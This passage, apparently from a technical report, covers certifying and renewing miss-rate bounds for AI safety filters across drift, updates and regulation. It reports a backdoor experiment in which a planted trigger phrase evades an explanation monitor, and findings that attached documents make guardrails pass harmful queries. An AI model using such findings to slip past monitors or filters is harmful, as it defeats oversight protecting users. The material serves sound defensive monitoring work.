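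The study also monitors explanations by measuring how far the importance of each input feature has moved from its original profile. One experiment planted a rare phrase in the training data, so that adding it to a message made the classifier predict heavy forwarding. As the phrase was planted more often, the attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%, while ordinary accuracy on data with the same phrase improved. The explanation measure also rose, from 0.10 to 0.18, but stayed below the study's limit of 0.20. In a similar experiment with a small language model, the attack succeeded almost every time, and explanations computed on clean inputs did not reveal it.

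### What a label-free signal can justify

A label-free signal can justify labelling more requests, labelling them sooner, or concentrating extra labels on the kind of traffic that has changed. If a miss would do serious harm, it can also justify suspending the filter as a precaution while reviewers work. Any labelled test that follows should use fresh requests and have its own share of the error probability, because an operator who starts a new test after every disturbance will eventually get a favourable result by chance.

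A steady signal can't justify labelling less or extending a certificate. On the Telegram data, an operator who skipped the April labels because the signal had just fallen from 0.247 to 0.242 would have overlooked a rise in the true error from 27.5% to 30.9%.

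## What happens to the bound when the system changes

A certificate can lose its basis when the operator changes the filter, even if traffic stays the same. The binomial calculation applies to one fixed set of requests, those that the tested version would miss. A new version misses a different set, and the old count of misses does not limit the size of that set. In principle, the new version could miss every prohibited request, however good the previous one was.

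Testing each release from scratch takes 299 fresh positives and about 59,800 labels. The operator can often avoid this by running both versions on the same requests and seeing where their decisions differ.

### Kinds of change

| Change | Effect on decisions | What happens to the old bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower threshold, or an extra blocking rule | The filter flags everything it flagged before, and more | It still holds |
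| Higher threshold | The filter passes requests that score between the two thresholds | It may be too low |
| New weights or a new prompt | Any decision may change | It may be too low |
| Retrieved documents, which the system looks up and adds to the request | Any decision may change | It may be too low |
| Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits | Mostly decisions near the threshold change | It may be too low |
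| A supplier replaces a hosted model without notice | Any decision may change, and the old version is gone | It may be too low, and the operator may not know |

Lowering the threshold raises the false-alarm rate but can't make the system miss a case it would have caught before. All the other changes can, including some that look purely technical.

Adding retrieved documents to a query, for example, can raise a safety filter's miss rate even when the documents are harmless. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five filters on 6,795 harmful queries, with and without five Wikipedia passages attached to each. The passages changed the filters' decisions on 3% to 24% of the queries, with an average of 10.9%. On average, 72% of these changes were from flagging a query to passing it, and the miss rate rose by about seven percentage points. The least stable filter,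 Llama Guard 4, changed 24% of its decisions, 90% of them from flagging to passing, so it newly passed about 22% of the harmful queries. One passage was enough to cause most of the changes. More reasoning effort and a prompt adapted to the added context both helped only slightly.

Quantisation reduces the computing resources a model needs and often leaves its accuracy almost unchanged. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports that accuracy can stay similar even when there are many *flips*, or answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If a quantised filter misses 40 prohibited requests a month that the original caught, and catches 40 that the original missed, its miss rate is unchanged. But the operator needs labelled requests to find out whether the flips cancel out.

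Several groups have tried to predict flips. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) relates the number of changed decisions to the distance between the two versions' output probabilities, using 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed models. The relationship held in two pre-registered tests, except on code for two new models. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites evidence that most of the damage from 4-bit quantisation occurs in cases where the full model already had low confidence.

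If quantisation moves no score by more than 0.01 and the threshold is 0.30, the filter can newly pass only requests that used to score between 0.30 and 0.31. An operator could therefore lower the threshold to 0.29 and keep the certificate. This works only if the 0.01 limit also holds for untested requests. Similarly, Usama and Qadir prove that when a model chooses the highest-scoring of several options, its decision can change only if the top two scores were within twice the largest shift.

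### The carry-over bound

Let R₀ be the miss rate of the old version and R₁ that of the new one. Every positive that the new version passes belongs to one of two groups: either the old version passed it too, or the old version flagged it. The first group makes up at most a share R₀ of all positives. If b is the share of positives in the second group, then

R₁ ≤ R₀ + b

The bound does not account for any improvement. If c is the share of positives that the old version missed and the new one catches, the exact relation is R₁ = R₀ + b − c.

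To find b, someone has to identify the positives among the newly passed requests. Without labels, the operator knows only u, the share of all requests that the old version flagged and the new one passes. In the worst case, all of these are prohibited, so

b ≤ u / prevalence

Suppose the filter receives one million requests a month, of which 5,000 are prohibited, and an update makes it pass 100 requests that it used to block, or one in 10,000 of all requests. If all 100 are prohibited, the miss rate rises by two percentage points. A filter with a certified miss rate of 1% could then miss 3% of prohibited requests. The table gives the largest possible increase for other values.

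| Share of all requests newly passed | Prevalence 5% | Prevalence 0.5% | Prevalence 0.05% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 points | 20 points | No useful bound |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 points | 2 points | 20 points |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 points | 0.2 points | 2 points |

The operator can easily obtain the lower limit on prevalence that this calculation requires. If reviewers confirmed 4,950 prohibited requests among those the filter flagged in a month, the prevalence that month was at least 0.495%, however many the filter missed.

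### Labelling the newly passed requests

The worst case is pessimistic, because an update usually lets through more harmless requests that were previously blocked than prohibited ones. A reviewer can label all 100 newly passed requests to find out how many are prohibited. At 30 seconds per request, this takes 50 minutes, compared with about 500 hours for a full retest. If ten are prohibited, the update added at most 0.2 percentage points of misses that month. One wrong label can change this figure by 0.02 points, so a second reviewer should check the labels.

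Whether the certificate still holds depends on how far the original bound was below 1%. With 299 clean positives, that bound is 0.997%, so one newly passed prohibited request a month would push the total above 1%. With 500, the bound is 0.60%, which leaves room for 20 such requests a month.

To cover future months as well, the operator has to allow for chance in the count of newly passed prohibited requests. Suppose it assigns four percentage points of its 5% error probability to the old test and one to the comparison, and treats the month's million requests as independent draws with a known prevalence of 0.5%. The bound on the old version is then 0.64%. Eight newly passed prohibited requests add at most 0.35 percentage points, so the total stays just below 1%. With nine, the total exceeds 1%, and the operator has to find more evidence or reject the update.

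The comparison can't reveal a prohibited request that both versions pass. If attackers have found a new trick that works on both, the versions agree on it and b doesn't change. The carry-over bound therefore requires R₀ to be valid for current traffic. If distribution shift has made the certificate outdated, it stays outdated even when the versions agree on every request compared.

An operator that still has the positives from the original test can also run the new version on them. The labels describe the requests, so they remain valid when the filter changes. If the developers saw neither these requests nor any results from them, and the requests still represent current traffic, the binomial bound applies directly to the new version. Otherwise, the operator has to apply the corrections for reused test sets described earlier.

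Stored requests are especially useful when a supplier may replace a hosted model without notice. The operator can save 10,000 requests with the filter's decisions and resend them every week. A replacement that changes one decision in 1,000 would change about ten of the 10,000, and the chance of seeing no change is about 0.005%. Once the old model is gone, the operator can compare the new one only with these saved decisions. A supplier that trains on the requests it receives may have learned from the saved ones, so the operator should hold some back until it needs a real test.

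### Certifying updates from disagreements

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, turns the comparison of two versions into a continuous test called DISCERN. The quantity it bounds is Δ, the overall error rate of the new version minus that of the old one. Wherever the two versions make the same decision, they are both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements contribute to Δ. If the versions disagree on a share ρ of cases, then

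|Δ| ≤ ρ

The operator chooses the largest acceptable rise in the error rate, ε. DISCERN then works in two tiers. The first runs both versions on unlabelled traffic and tracks ρ with a confidence sequence. Once the upper limit for ρ falls below ε, the operator can accept the update without any labels.

If the disagreement rate is too high for that, reviewers label a random sample of the disagreements in the second tier. DISCERN divides each result by the probability of selecting that case and tracks Δ with another confidence sequence. The update passes when the upper limit for Δ is below ε, and DISCERN raises an alarm when the lower limit is above zero. An auxiliary model may set the probability of selecting each disagreement. A bad model wastes labels, but the verdict remains valid as long as the selection never depends on the true label.

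Labeling only disagreements can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. For updates that do no net harm, the variance of the difference between the two versions is about ρ, so the number of cases needed to estimate Δ to within ε grows with ρ/ε². Reviewers who label only disagreements need labels for a share ρ of those cases, so the number of labels grows with ρ²/ε² instead of ρ/ε². Balachandran proves that, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, no valid procedure can do better.

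The experiments covered 785 pairs of old and new models. In 715 of them, the models were classifiers for text, documents or images, and the updates included retraining, quantisation and training on deliberately corrupted labels. The other 70 were fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. With ε at one percentage point, 56% of 1,672 audits of benign updates needed no labels. In the 163 benign audits where the versions disagreed on more than 1% of cases, DISCERN needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when reviewers labelled every case. It gave an alarm in 651 of 660 audits of updates that raised the error rate by at least two percentage points, and none in 2,406 audits of updates that did not raise it.

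The saving comes mainly from labelling only disagreements. In a separate comparison on 29 benign updates with disagreement rates between 1% and 20%, DISCERN needed a median of 70 labels. Active labelling with the same auxiliary model, but without the restriction to disagreements, needed about 1,950, compared with 2,098 for labelling everything.

The 56% may be too optimistic for other systems. The updates in the 715 classifier pairs changed only the last layer and left the features fixed, so most benign updates altered almost no decisions. For retraining and 8-bit quantisation, the median disagreement rate was zero, to four decimal places. Among the fine-tuned language models, it reached 31%. An update's name was also a poor guide to its effect. Halving the rank of the last layer's weight matrix is an efficiency measure, like quantisation, but it raised the median error rate by 14 percentage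 points.

### Overall error and rare positives

DISCERN's standard verdict concerns overall error, which can fall while the miss rate rises to 100%. As shown earlier, a filter that passes everything makes fewer errors overall than the request filter does at its 1% limit. If the request filter was at that limit and an update made it pass everything, DISCERN would correctly certify that overall error had not risen.

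The tier without labels has the same weakness. Suppose an update allows the 4,950 prohibited requests that the old version caught and leaves every other decision unchanged. The two versions disagree on only 0.495% of requests, so with ε at one percentage point the update passes this tier even though it misses every prohibited request.

Balachandran offers separate verdicts for parts of the traffic, such as regions or languages, but this doesn't solve the problem because the operator must sort requests into these parts without labels, and it can't separate out prohibited requests that way.

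A better solution is to redefine the loss to count only misses, which DISCERN's theory permits. Only newly passed requests can then increase the loss, and the first tier becomes the carry-over bound without labels. The operator also has to multiply the permitted increase in the miss rate by the prevalence. An increase of one percentage point means 50 more misses per million requests, so ε must be 0.005% instead of 1%.

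This stricter test is feasible for very small updates because unlabelled traffic is plentiful. If the operator fixes the sample size in advance, the test needs about 60,000 requests, none of them newly passed, or roughly two days' traffic. If the operator checks continuously with the confidence sequence described earlier, the test needs about 313,000, or nine days' traffic. If the new version passes even one extra request in 10,000, the operator has to label the newly passed requests.

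### Updates that are meant to change decisions

A useful update is meant to change some decisions, so the old and new versions will disagree too often to pass a test based on total disagreement. Usama and Qadir therefore test whether an update changes decisions only where the developer intended. Before training, the developer declares this region of inputs, called a *declared change envelope*, and publishes a hash of the declaration. A hash is a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the text. After training, the operator runs both versions on unlabelled traffic and measures *leakage*, the share of decisions outside the region that have changed.

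The developer has to commit to the region first, since otherwise they could draw it around whatever had changed and report no leakage. The size of the region also matters, because a region that covers all inputs has no leakage either.

Usama and Qadir measured leakage mainly on multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven fields. For updates that taught a model medicine, law or a new labelling policy, only 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were inside the declared region. The medical update to the Qwen2.5-7B model changed 22.1% of decisions on medical questions and 9.9% of decisions on other subjects. These changes were hard to see in average accuracy. For the medical and legal updates to the two main models, accuracy outside the region moved by at most 1.3 percentage points, even though 7% to 13% of answers there switched between right and wrong.

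The policy update taught the models to file science and technology news under business, but it also changed decisions outside news classification. More than 80% of those other changes were moves to option C. In the training data, science was always option D and business always option C, so the models partly learned to prefer the letter C. Shuffling the options during training reduced leakage in Qwen from 21.8% to 7.9% and preserved the intended change.

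*Anchoring* reduced leakage much further. It adds a penalty during training whenever the new model's output probabilities move away from the old model's on a set of unlabelled prompts, which must have the same format as the traffic to be protected. On Qwen, anchoring cut leakage from 9.9% to 3.3% for the medical update and from 21.8% to 1.6% for the policy update. A stronger penalty cut it to 1.4% and 1.1%. None of the ordinary updates of this type could meet a 5% limit on leakage, but anchored medical, legal and policy updates to both main models met it after 200 to 1,750 unlabelled questions.

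On a larger set of medical questions, the penalty reduced Qwen's accuracy gain from 2.8 percentage points with the ordinary update to between 1.5 and 2.2 points with the anchored versions. It left large intended changes almost unchanged. Applying a similar penalty to the training prompts instead was much less useful, because at full strength it met the 5% limit only by removing nearly all of the policy change.

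A 5% limit on leakage is still far too loose to protect a miss rate. For the request filter, it would allow nearly 50,000 changed decisions a month, ten times the number of prohibited requests. When Usama and Qadir used anchoring while training Qwen on 400 deliberately false facts, leakage was only 5.3%, but the update changed about 90% of decisions in one small group of questions about related subjects. They recommend declaring important groups and testing them separately. Prohibited requests would be such a group, but finding them requires labels.

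The declaration can still help the operator plan its labelling. If an update is declared to affect only medical requests, the operator expects newly passed requests on that subject and can have reviewers check them thoroughly. A newly passed request on any other subject is a warning sign that the update has affected other requests too.

### Decisions that change without an update

The same model can also make different decisions on the same input. Servers process requests in batches, and the size and content of a batch affect how the hardware rounds its calculations. These small differences can reverse a decision when two options are nearly tied. When Usama and Qadir changed only the batches, 0.71% of Qwen's multiple-choice decisions changed, as did 0.95% of Llama-3.1-8B's.

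At Qwen's rate, the request filter would change 7,100 decisions a month without any update. If half of those changed from flagging to passing, the carry-over bound without labels would add 71 percentage points to the miss rate of an unchanged filter. Decisions may change much less often in a filter whose scores are mostly far from the threshold. The operator should measure how often they change by running the old version twice on the same inputs before comparing it with the new version.

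The original certificate remains valid despite this noise if the test ran under normal operating conditions. A prohibited request that gets through half the time then counts as half a miss on average, both in the test and in use. But the noise inflates b, because b counts the catches that become misses and not the misses that become catches (c). If the operator also has the newly flagged requests labelled, it can estimate b − c, in which the noise cancels on average.

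*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision models, describes a related correction from earlier work that subtracts the flips caused by restarts and by changes of batch or software engine from the flips seen after quantisation. This separates the effect of quantisation from the noise, but it doesn't show whether the extra flips are misses.

The noise grows with output length until a comparison is no longer possible. Usama and Qadir gave the models 2,000 opening prompts from real chat conversations and used a larger model to judge whether the answers changed in substance. Changing only the batches altered 21.4% of Qwen's answers and 11.4% of Llama's, so no update could meet a leakage limit of 5% or even 10%, with or without anchoring. A certificate for a chatbot's free-form answers would therefore need a different method, such as reducing each answer to a decision that stays stable between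 runs or using software that gives the same result in every batch.

### Small losses over many updates

A small increase in the miss rate can be acceptable for a single update, but the increases add up. Suppose the operator accepts any update that raises the miss rate by at most 0.1 percentage points over the previous version. A filter that starts with a miss rate of 0.5% could reach 1.5% after ten updates, even if every comparison was correct.

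Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*, and it occurs when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same effect in diagnostic software that developers update repeatedly. Under the rule they examined, an update is acceptable if neither its sensitivity nor its specificity (the share of negatives the software correctly passes) falls by more than five percentage points, and at least one of them improves.

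In one simulation, a developer submits updates that each lower one measure by 2.5 points and raise the other by 1.25, switching which measure drops each time. Each update meets the rule when compared with the previous version, but every two updates lower both measures by 1.25 points. If the regulator approves 20 in a row, both are 12.5 points lower than at the start. Comparing each update only with the last approved version consistently led to this kind of decline in the simulation.

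Feng and colleagues prevented gradual decline across updates by requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version. Their procedure uses fixed-sequence testing, starting with the oldest version, so the comparisons for one update need no correction for multiple testing. It still has to limit the total error probability over successive updates.

Comparing updates only with the original version has a different weakness. It allows a developer to improve the software and then let it get worse again. In another simulation, proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Comparison with the original version performed worst, and comparison with the latest version performed best. All these policies assume that the developer can propose any update, but the two with guarantees also assume that the patient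 population stays the same.

For a miss-rate certificate, comparison with the original is enough, because the certificate promises only that the rate stays below α. If bₜ is the share of positives that update t newly passes, the miss rate after T updates satisfies

R_T ≤ R₀ + b₁ + b₂ + … + b_T

The bound from 500 clean positives is 0.60%, so all future updates together can let through 20 prohibited requests a month that the system previously caught before the total reaches 1%. If each update lets through five such requests a month, the total reaches 1% after four updates.

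The sum can overstate the damage, because a later update may catch requests that an earlier one let through. The operator can avoid this by comparing the newest version directly with the one it originally tested. Any positive that the original flagged and the newest version passes must have changed from flagged to passed in at least one update, so the total from the direct comparison never exceeds the sum.

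Usama and Qadir applied four anchored updates in sequence and measured what share of decisions outside all the declared regions differed from the original model's. The true figures were 4.3% for Qwen and 5.8% for Llama. Adding the bounds for the separate updates gave much looser limits (12.0% and 17.6%) than comparing the updated model directly with the original (5.2% and 6.8%). Without anchoring, the true figures were 19.0% and 41.1%.

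Limiting the probability of a false verdict over a series of tests does not prevent bio-creep. Balachandran divides that probability among the tests so that, with high probability, no verdict in an unlimited series of updates is false, and describes this as ruling out bio-creep. But each correct verdict still allows the error rate to rise by almost ε, so with ε at one percentage point, ten correct verdicts allow a total rise of almost ten points.

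Direct comparison requires the operator to keep the original version running, which is easy for its own models but often impossible for a hosted one. If the supplier has withdrawn the original, the operator can add up the separate losses if it compared each pair of versions while both were available. If the supplier replaces a version without notice, the operator has only its saved decisions and stored positives. If those are too few or too old, it has to test the new version from scratch.

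## Writing the renewal rules in advance

After a shift in traffic, an update or an alarm, someone has to decide whether the filter's certificate is still valid. This is usually the operator, who has an interest in keeping it. A *renewal plan* sets the rules for these decisions before the first test. It lists *triggers*, conditions that suspend the certificate or require a new test. For each trigger, it states what the operator measures, where the data come from, who decides and what happens next.

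### Excuses after the results

Even a little discretion over the results can make a test much easier to pass. A filter that misses exactly 1% of prohibited requests has a 5% chance of catching all 299 in the basic test. If the operator may excuse one miss as a borderline case after seeing the results, the chance of passing rises to 20%, and if it may excuse two, to 42%. The operator could also leave out a language or start the count a month later, and each choice might sound reasonable on its own.

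Levy and Perl want every retest to use the same publicly stated tolerance α as the original test, so that it either confirms or defeats the certificate. This stops an operator from loosening α when a filter gets worse. But a failed retest is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a filter that meets its limit often fails a small test. The plan should withhold renewal after a failure without declaring that the filter violates its limit.

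Operators will sometimes need to amend the plan. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) studies monitors whose rules an AI system may propose to rewrite. Each event is judged by the rules in force when it occurred, so a later revision cannot turn an old failure into a success. For the filter, this means that a new content policy cannot erase last month's misses. A proposed rule must also do well on cases the designer has marked as protected, because good overall results can hide failures there. The operator can also publish a hash of the plan, as with a declared change envelope.

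### Deriving an expiry date

Suppose the filter catches all 500 prohibited requests in its test, which gives an upper bound of 0.6%. The operator assumes that the miss rate rises by at most 0.05 percentage points a month, or 2.5 more misses a month among 5,000 prohibited requests. If U is the bound and v the assumed monthly drift, the certificate lasts

T = (α − U) / v = (1% − 0.6%) / 0.05 points = 8 months

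The table shows how much the result depends on both numbers.

| Test without a miss | Upper bound | Drift of 0.02 points a month | Drift of 0.05 points a month | Drift of 0.1 points a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 299 positives | 0.997% | 5 days | 2 days | 1 day |
| 500 positives | 0.60% | 20 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 1,000 positives | 0.30% | 35 months | 14 months | 7 months |

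A filter that barely passes gets a certificate that expires almost at once, so the minimum test makes little sense for a system that will stay in use. A larger sample makes the certificate last longer and improves the chance of an honest renewal later.

The drift rate is an assumption, and past tests do little to confirm it. Suppose the filter missed one of 500 positives last year and three of 500 this year. The estimated drift is 0.4 percentage points a year, or about 0.03 a month, but the standard error is about as large as the estimate. The data are also consistent with a drift of 0.09 points a month, which would shorten the certificate's life from eight months to about four and a half. Similarly, Lanotte's statistical bound applies to the cases already observed, and extending it to later cases requires an additional assumption of stability.

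The formula also assumes that the miss rate rises gradually. A new trick that spreads through a forum in a weekend can use up the whole margin, so a plan needs triggers besides a date.

The certificate's term should start on the date the sampled requests arrived, because drift begins then. If reviewers take a month to label the requests, an eight-month certificate has seven months left when the operator receives it.

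### Volume, updates, new users and incidents

A limit on the *volume* of decisions caps the total harm between tests. At a miss rate of 1%, the filter passes up to 400 prohibited requests in eight months. If traffic doubles, it passes that many in four months, and a limit of eight million requests would end the certificate then. The operator should count all requests in the server logs, because a count of detected prohibited requests would leave out the misses.

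A *system change* uses up the same margin as drift, so the operator can measure both in the same unit. Earlier sections showed how to bound the share of positives that the old version caught but the update passes. If that share is 0.1 percentage points, the filter has 0.1 points less room for drift, and the bound expires two months sooner.

For a *new population or use*, such as another language or product, the threshold assumes the worst case, in which the filter misses every prohibited request from the new source. With a bound of 0.6% on the miss rate for the rest, the total stays below 1% only if the new source supplies less than 0.4% of all prohibited requests, or about 20 a month. The operator can't observe that share directly, but it can count all requests from the source. If these are prohibited no more often than other requests, the threshold is about 4,000 requests a month.

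A *serious incident* needs a more careful definition. A filter at its limit passes 50 prohibited requests a month, so a single miss is no sign that the certificate is wrong. Even a miss that leads to serious harm may be compatible with a valid bound. If one miss in 1,000 causes such harm, a filter at its limit produces one of these incidents about every 20 months. The incident is still a good reason to search stored traffic for similar requests. If the test did not cover requests of that kind and reviewers find 20 more such misses in a month, those misses use up the margin of 0.4 points. The incident itself should not go into the next test sample, because the operator selected it for being a miss.

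### False alarms, late alarms and what follows them

The statistical alarm described earlier sounds when the capital in a bet against the 1% limit reaches 20, which keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below 5%. Raising the threshold to 100 lowers that bound to 1%, but also delays the alarm. If the miss rate doubles to 2%, the alarm takes about 1,180 labelled positives to sound instead of 765. At 50 labelled positives a month, that is almost two years instead of 15 months. During the extra wait, the filter passes about 410 more prohibited requests than the 1% limit allows.

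Two thresholds work better than one. At a capital of 5, the operator could quadruple its random labelling from 10,000 to 40,000 requests a month, and at 20 it suspends the certificate. If the miss rate doubles, the capital takes about eight months to reach the first threshold and another two to reach the second, so suspension comes after ten months instead of 15. The total number of labels is about the same, but reviewers finish them sooner. The probability of a false warning is up to 20% over the whole period, but a false warning adds only 250 hours of labelling a month.

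Ten months is still longer than the certificate's eight-month life, so the alarm mainly protects against collapses, and the expiry date protects against slow decline.

The right response to an alarm depends on what the system does. A faulty diagnostic program can be switched off to stop its errors, but switching off the filter would let every prohibited request through. The filter should therefore keep running while its certificate is suspended, with a lower threshold or with people checking some of the requests it passes. Checking the 25,000 highest-scoring passed requests each month would take reviewers about 208 hours.

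In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) describe a controller that chooses such responses automatically, using an upper bound on the current error rate. It computes the bound by labeling a random sample from a recent window. While the bound is within the limit, the system may operate and make corrections that take few resources. Otherwise the system refers cases to people or declines to answer, and the controller escalates to restoring an earlier version or retraining. *Cooldowns*, or minimum waiting times, prevent it from doing either too often. In tests on tissue images, pictures in several visual styles and synthetic data, they report almost no violations with moderate use of resources, and better results than with alarms alone or retraining on a schedule.

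The controller defaults to caution when evidence is missing, which is right for safety. But the filter gets only 50 labelled positives a month, and even a single test needs 299 of them with no misses. Any window shorter than six months would therefore keep the filter in emergency mode permanently, however good it is. When positives are rare, an operator has to rely on the expiry date and its assumed drift for most of the time between tests.

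### Dividing δ among successive certificates

The risk of a wrong certificate accumulates over successive tests, as it does over subgroups. An operator who wants a single 5% limit for the whole series has to divide it. With a known number of tests, it can divide δ equally. If the number is open, it can give test t the share

δₜ = 6δ / (π²t²)

The shares add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The table gives them for δ = 5%.

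| Test | Error probability | Positives without a miss, α = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.04% | 348 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 486 |
| 3 | 0.34% | 567 |
| 4 | 0.19% | 624 |
| 5 | 0.12% | 668 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 806 |

The tenth test needs little more than twice as many positives as the first. With an equal split over ten tests, each test would need 528 positives. From the third test onwards, that is fewer than the unequal split requires, but the series has to stop at ten tests.

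Whether to divide δ depends on what the 5% should cover. An operator could give every certificate its own 5%, provided it says so and tests only once per certificate. Repeating failed tests would raise the chance of a false pass above 5%. A filter that misses 1% of prohibited requests has a 22% chance of passing at least one of five 299-request tests on fresh samples, and about a 50% chance of passing at least one of 14. If the record shows only the pass, readers cannot tell that the filter failed earlier tests.

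Every attempt must therefore use up its share of δ, even if the operator abandons or never reports it. After a failure, the operator may improve the filter and test again with the next share. The operator may also retest the same filter, since it could have failed by bad luck, but only with the next attempt's smaller error probability and larger sample. The operator may not add positives to the failed sample unless the plan specified a method that allows for this.

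### Certified Adaptive Refresh

Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, combine a series of certificates with continuous monitoring. Their system answers questions from documents held at several sites and returns a set of candidate answers. A miss is a set that leaves out the correct answer. The operator may replace the model, the documents or the threshold as often as it likes, for any reason, under three conditions:

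- It chooses the new configuration first and only then draws fresh labelled questions to calibrate it.
- It charges every attempt at certification to one budget, even if it discards the result.
- It fixes the threshold, the certified limit and the monitor's bet before each question arrives.

Each configuration gets an *allowance*, an upper bound on its miss rate from the fresh calibration sample. A single betting process then runs across all configurations, and its capital grows on average only if misses exceed the current allowance. The alarm sounds when the capital reaches 1/δₑ. If every correctly certified configuration stays within its allowance, then

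Pr(the alarm ever sounds) ≤ δₑ + δ_cal

The first term comes from Ville's inequality, which applies as long as every certificate in use is correct. The second covers the chance that at least one certificate is wrong. The number of replacements doesn't appear in the bound because the budget for certificates already covers every replacement.

In simulations, error rates exceeded their limits when an operator broke a condition. In one simulation with 100 replacements, certifying each at the full 5% led to an alarm or a wrong certificate in 99% of runs. When the certificates shared a 5% budget, this happened in 4.9% of runs, within the combined limit of 10%. In another simulation, setting the allowance after seeing the outcome raised the false-alarm rate to 15%, three times its limit.

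Dubey and Huo also replayed the language model Qwen2.5's stored answers to multiple-choice questions. Some runs switched to a single subject after 500 questions, and a separate audit classed the switch as harmful if it pushed the miss rate above the allowance. The monitor raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful switch and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless switch or no switch. It was less reliable when the miss rate rose only slightly above the allowance. On synthetic data with a 10% allowance, it detected a rise to 12.3% in 60% of runs and a rise to 14.6% or more in at least 98.7%.

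A further experiment replaced the model with a smaller one. Fresh calibration held the miss rate at 8.9%, below the target of 10%, while reusing the old model's calibration data let it rise to 15.4%. However, 100 calibration questions could not support an allowance below 17.5%, and a monitor that compares misses with 17.5% is not designed to sound an alarm at 15.4%. For the request filter, the operator should either refuse to deploy any version whose allowance exceeds α or run the alarm directly against α. With the second option, the false-alarm limit is also just δₑ, because it does not depend on the certificates.

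The allowance from calibration remains valid only if the distribution of scores stays the same while a configuration is in service. The guarantee doesn't cover free-form answers, recovery after an alarm, or labels that are missing for reasons connected to the outcome. The detection results also depend on plentiful labels, because every question in the experiments counted as a positive with a known answer. For the filter, collecting 5,000 positives would take a month if reviewers found every prohibited request, but more than eight years if they found 50 a month.

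### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek authorisation for changes in advance. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application, and once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer may make the listed changes without a new application for each. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends describing the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The 2024 edition explains that "should" in such guidance means recommended, not required. Some modifications still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

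One authorised plan, for software made by Caption Health, is partly public. The software uses ultrasound images to estimate the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software*, the company may train the software on more data, add new camera views, optimise the code and make it faster. Each new version must meet numerical criteria. For example, it must select suitable video clips with a sensitivity of 80%, and the root mean square deviation between its estimates and the experts' must be within 9.2 percentage points. The version tested before the plan had a deviation of 7.2 points on 186 patient studies, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.6 to 7.7.

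The plan also requires a minimum share of new data in each test set and limits how often the company may use a test set for the same purpose. These rules address the reuse of test data, but the public summary doesn't give the minimum share or the limit. The 80% sensitivity corresponds to a miss rate of 20%, but a miss here means that the software fails to identify a usable clip rather than a disease.

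The general rule, eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, requires manufacturers to document planned changes, test on independent data, and include enough cases from important patient groups to give confidence intervals for each. It sets no numerical limit or expiry date, so the numbers come from the individual plan. The agency granted Caption Health's request in February 2023, and the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) added the rule to the federal code in June 2026.

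Another example in the guidance is closer to a miss-rate certificate. StarFish Medical, which publishes advice for device makers, describes it as software that monitors intensive-care patients for signs of instability. The manufacturer may retrain it to reduce false alarms if sensitivity stays within a margin set in advance. This prevents bio-creep if the manufacturer measures the margin from the original version, but not if it measures from the latest one.

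The law also lets FDA require that a plan include performance requirements and a duty to notify if the device doesn't function as intended under the plan, according to the agency's slides on the statute. Other countries may adopt similar systems. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for such plans.

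Generative AI will make the list of changes longer. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists components that could alter such a device if changed, including the underlying model, prompts, retrieval and guardrails. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That would be risky for rare failures, given the detection times above. The discussion paper sets no current expectations, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical* (2026), but it raises the possibility that manufacturers will have to monitor the foundation model underneath their own.

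### European rules and developers' policies

The EU AI Act (2024) requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes the provider specified in advance in the technical documentation don't count as substantial. This resembles the American plan, except that many providers assess themselves.

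The Act also contains several of the triggers discussed here. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life under a monitoring plan, and they must report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. Certificates from independent assessors expire after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. A four-year certificate for a filter with a margin of 0.4 points would be safe only if the miss rate rose by less than 0.01 points a month. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

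Levy and Perl argue that no major framework, including the Act, specifies an acceptable level of risk in measurable terms. The Act indeed sets no number, but it does require providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand. A provider could meet this requirement with a miss-rate bound and a renewal plan, though it could still choose an undemanding threshold.

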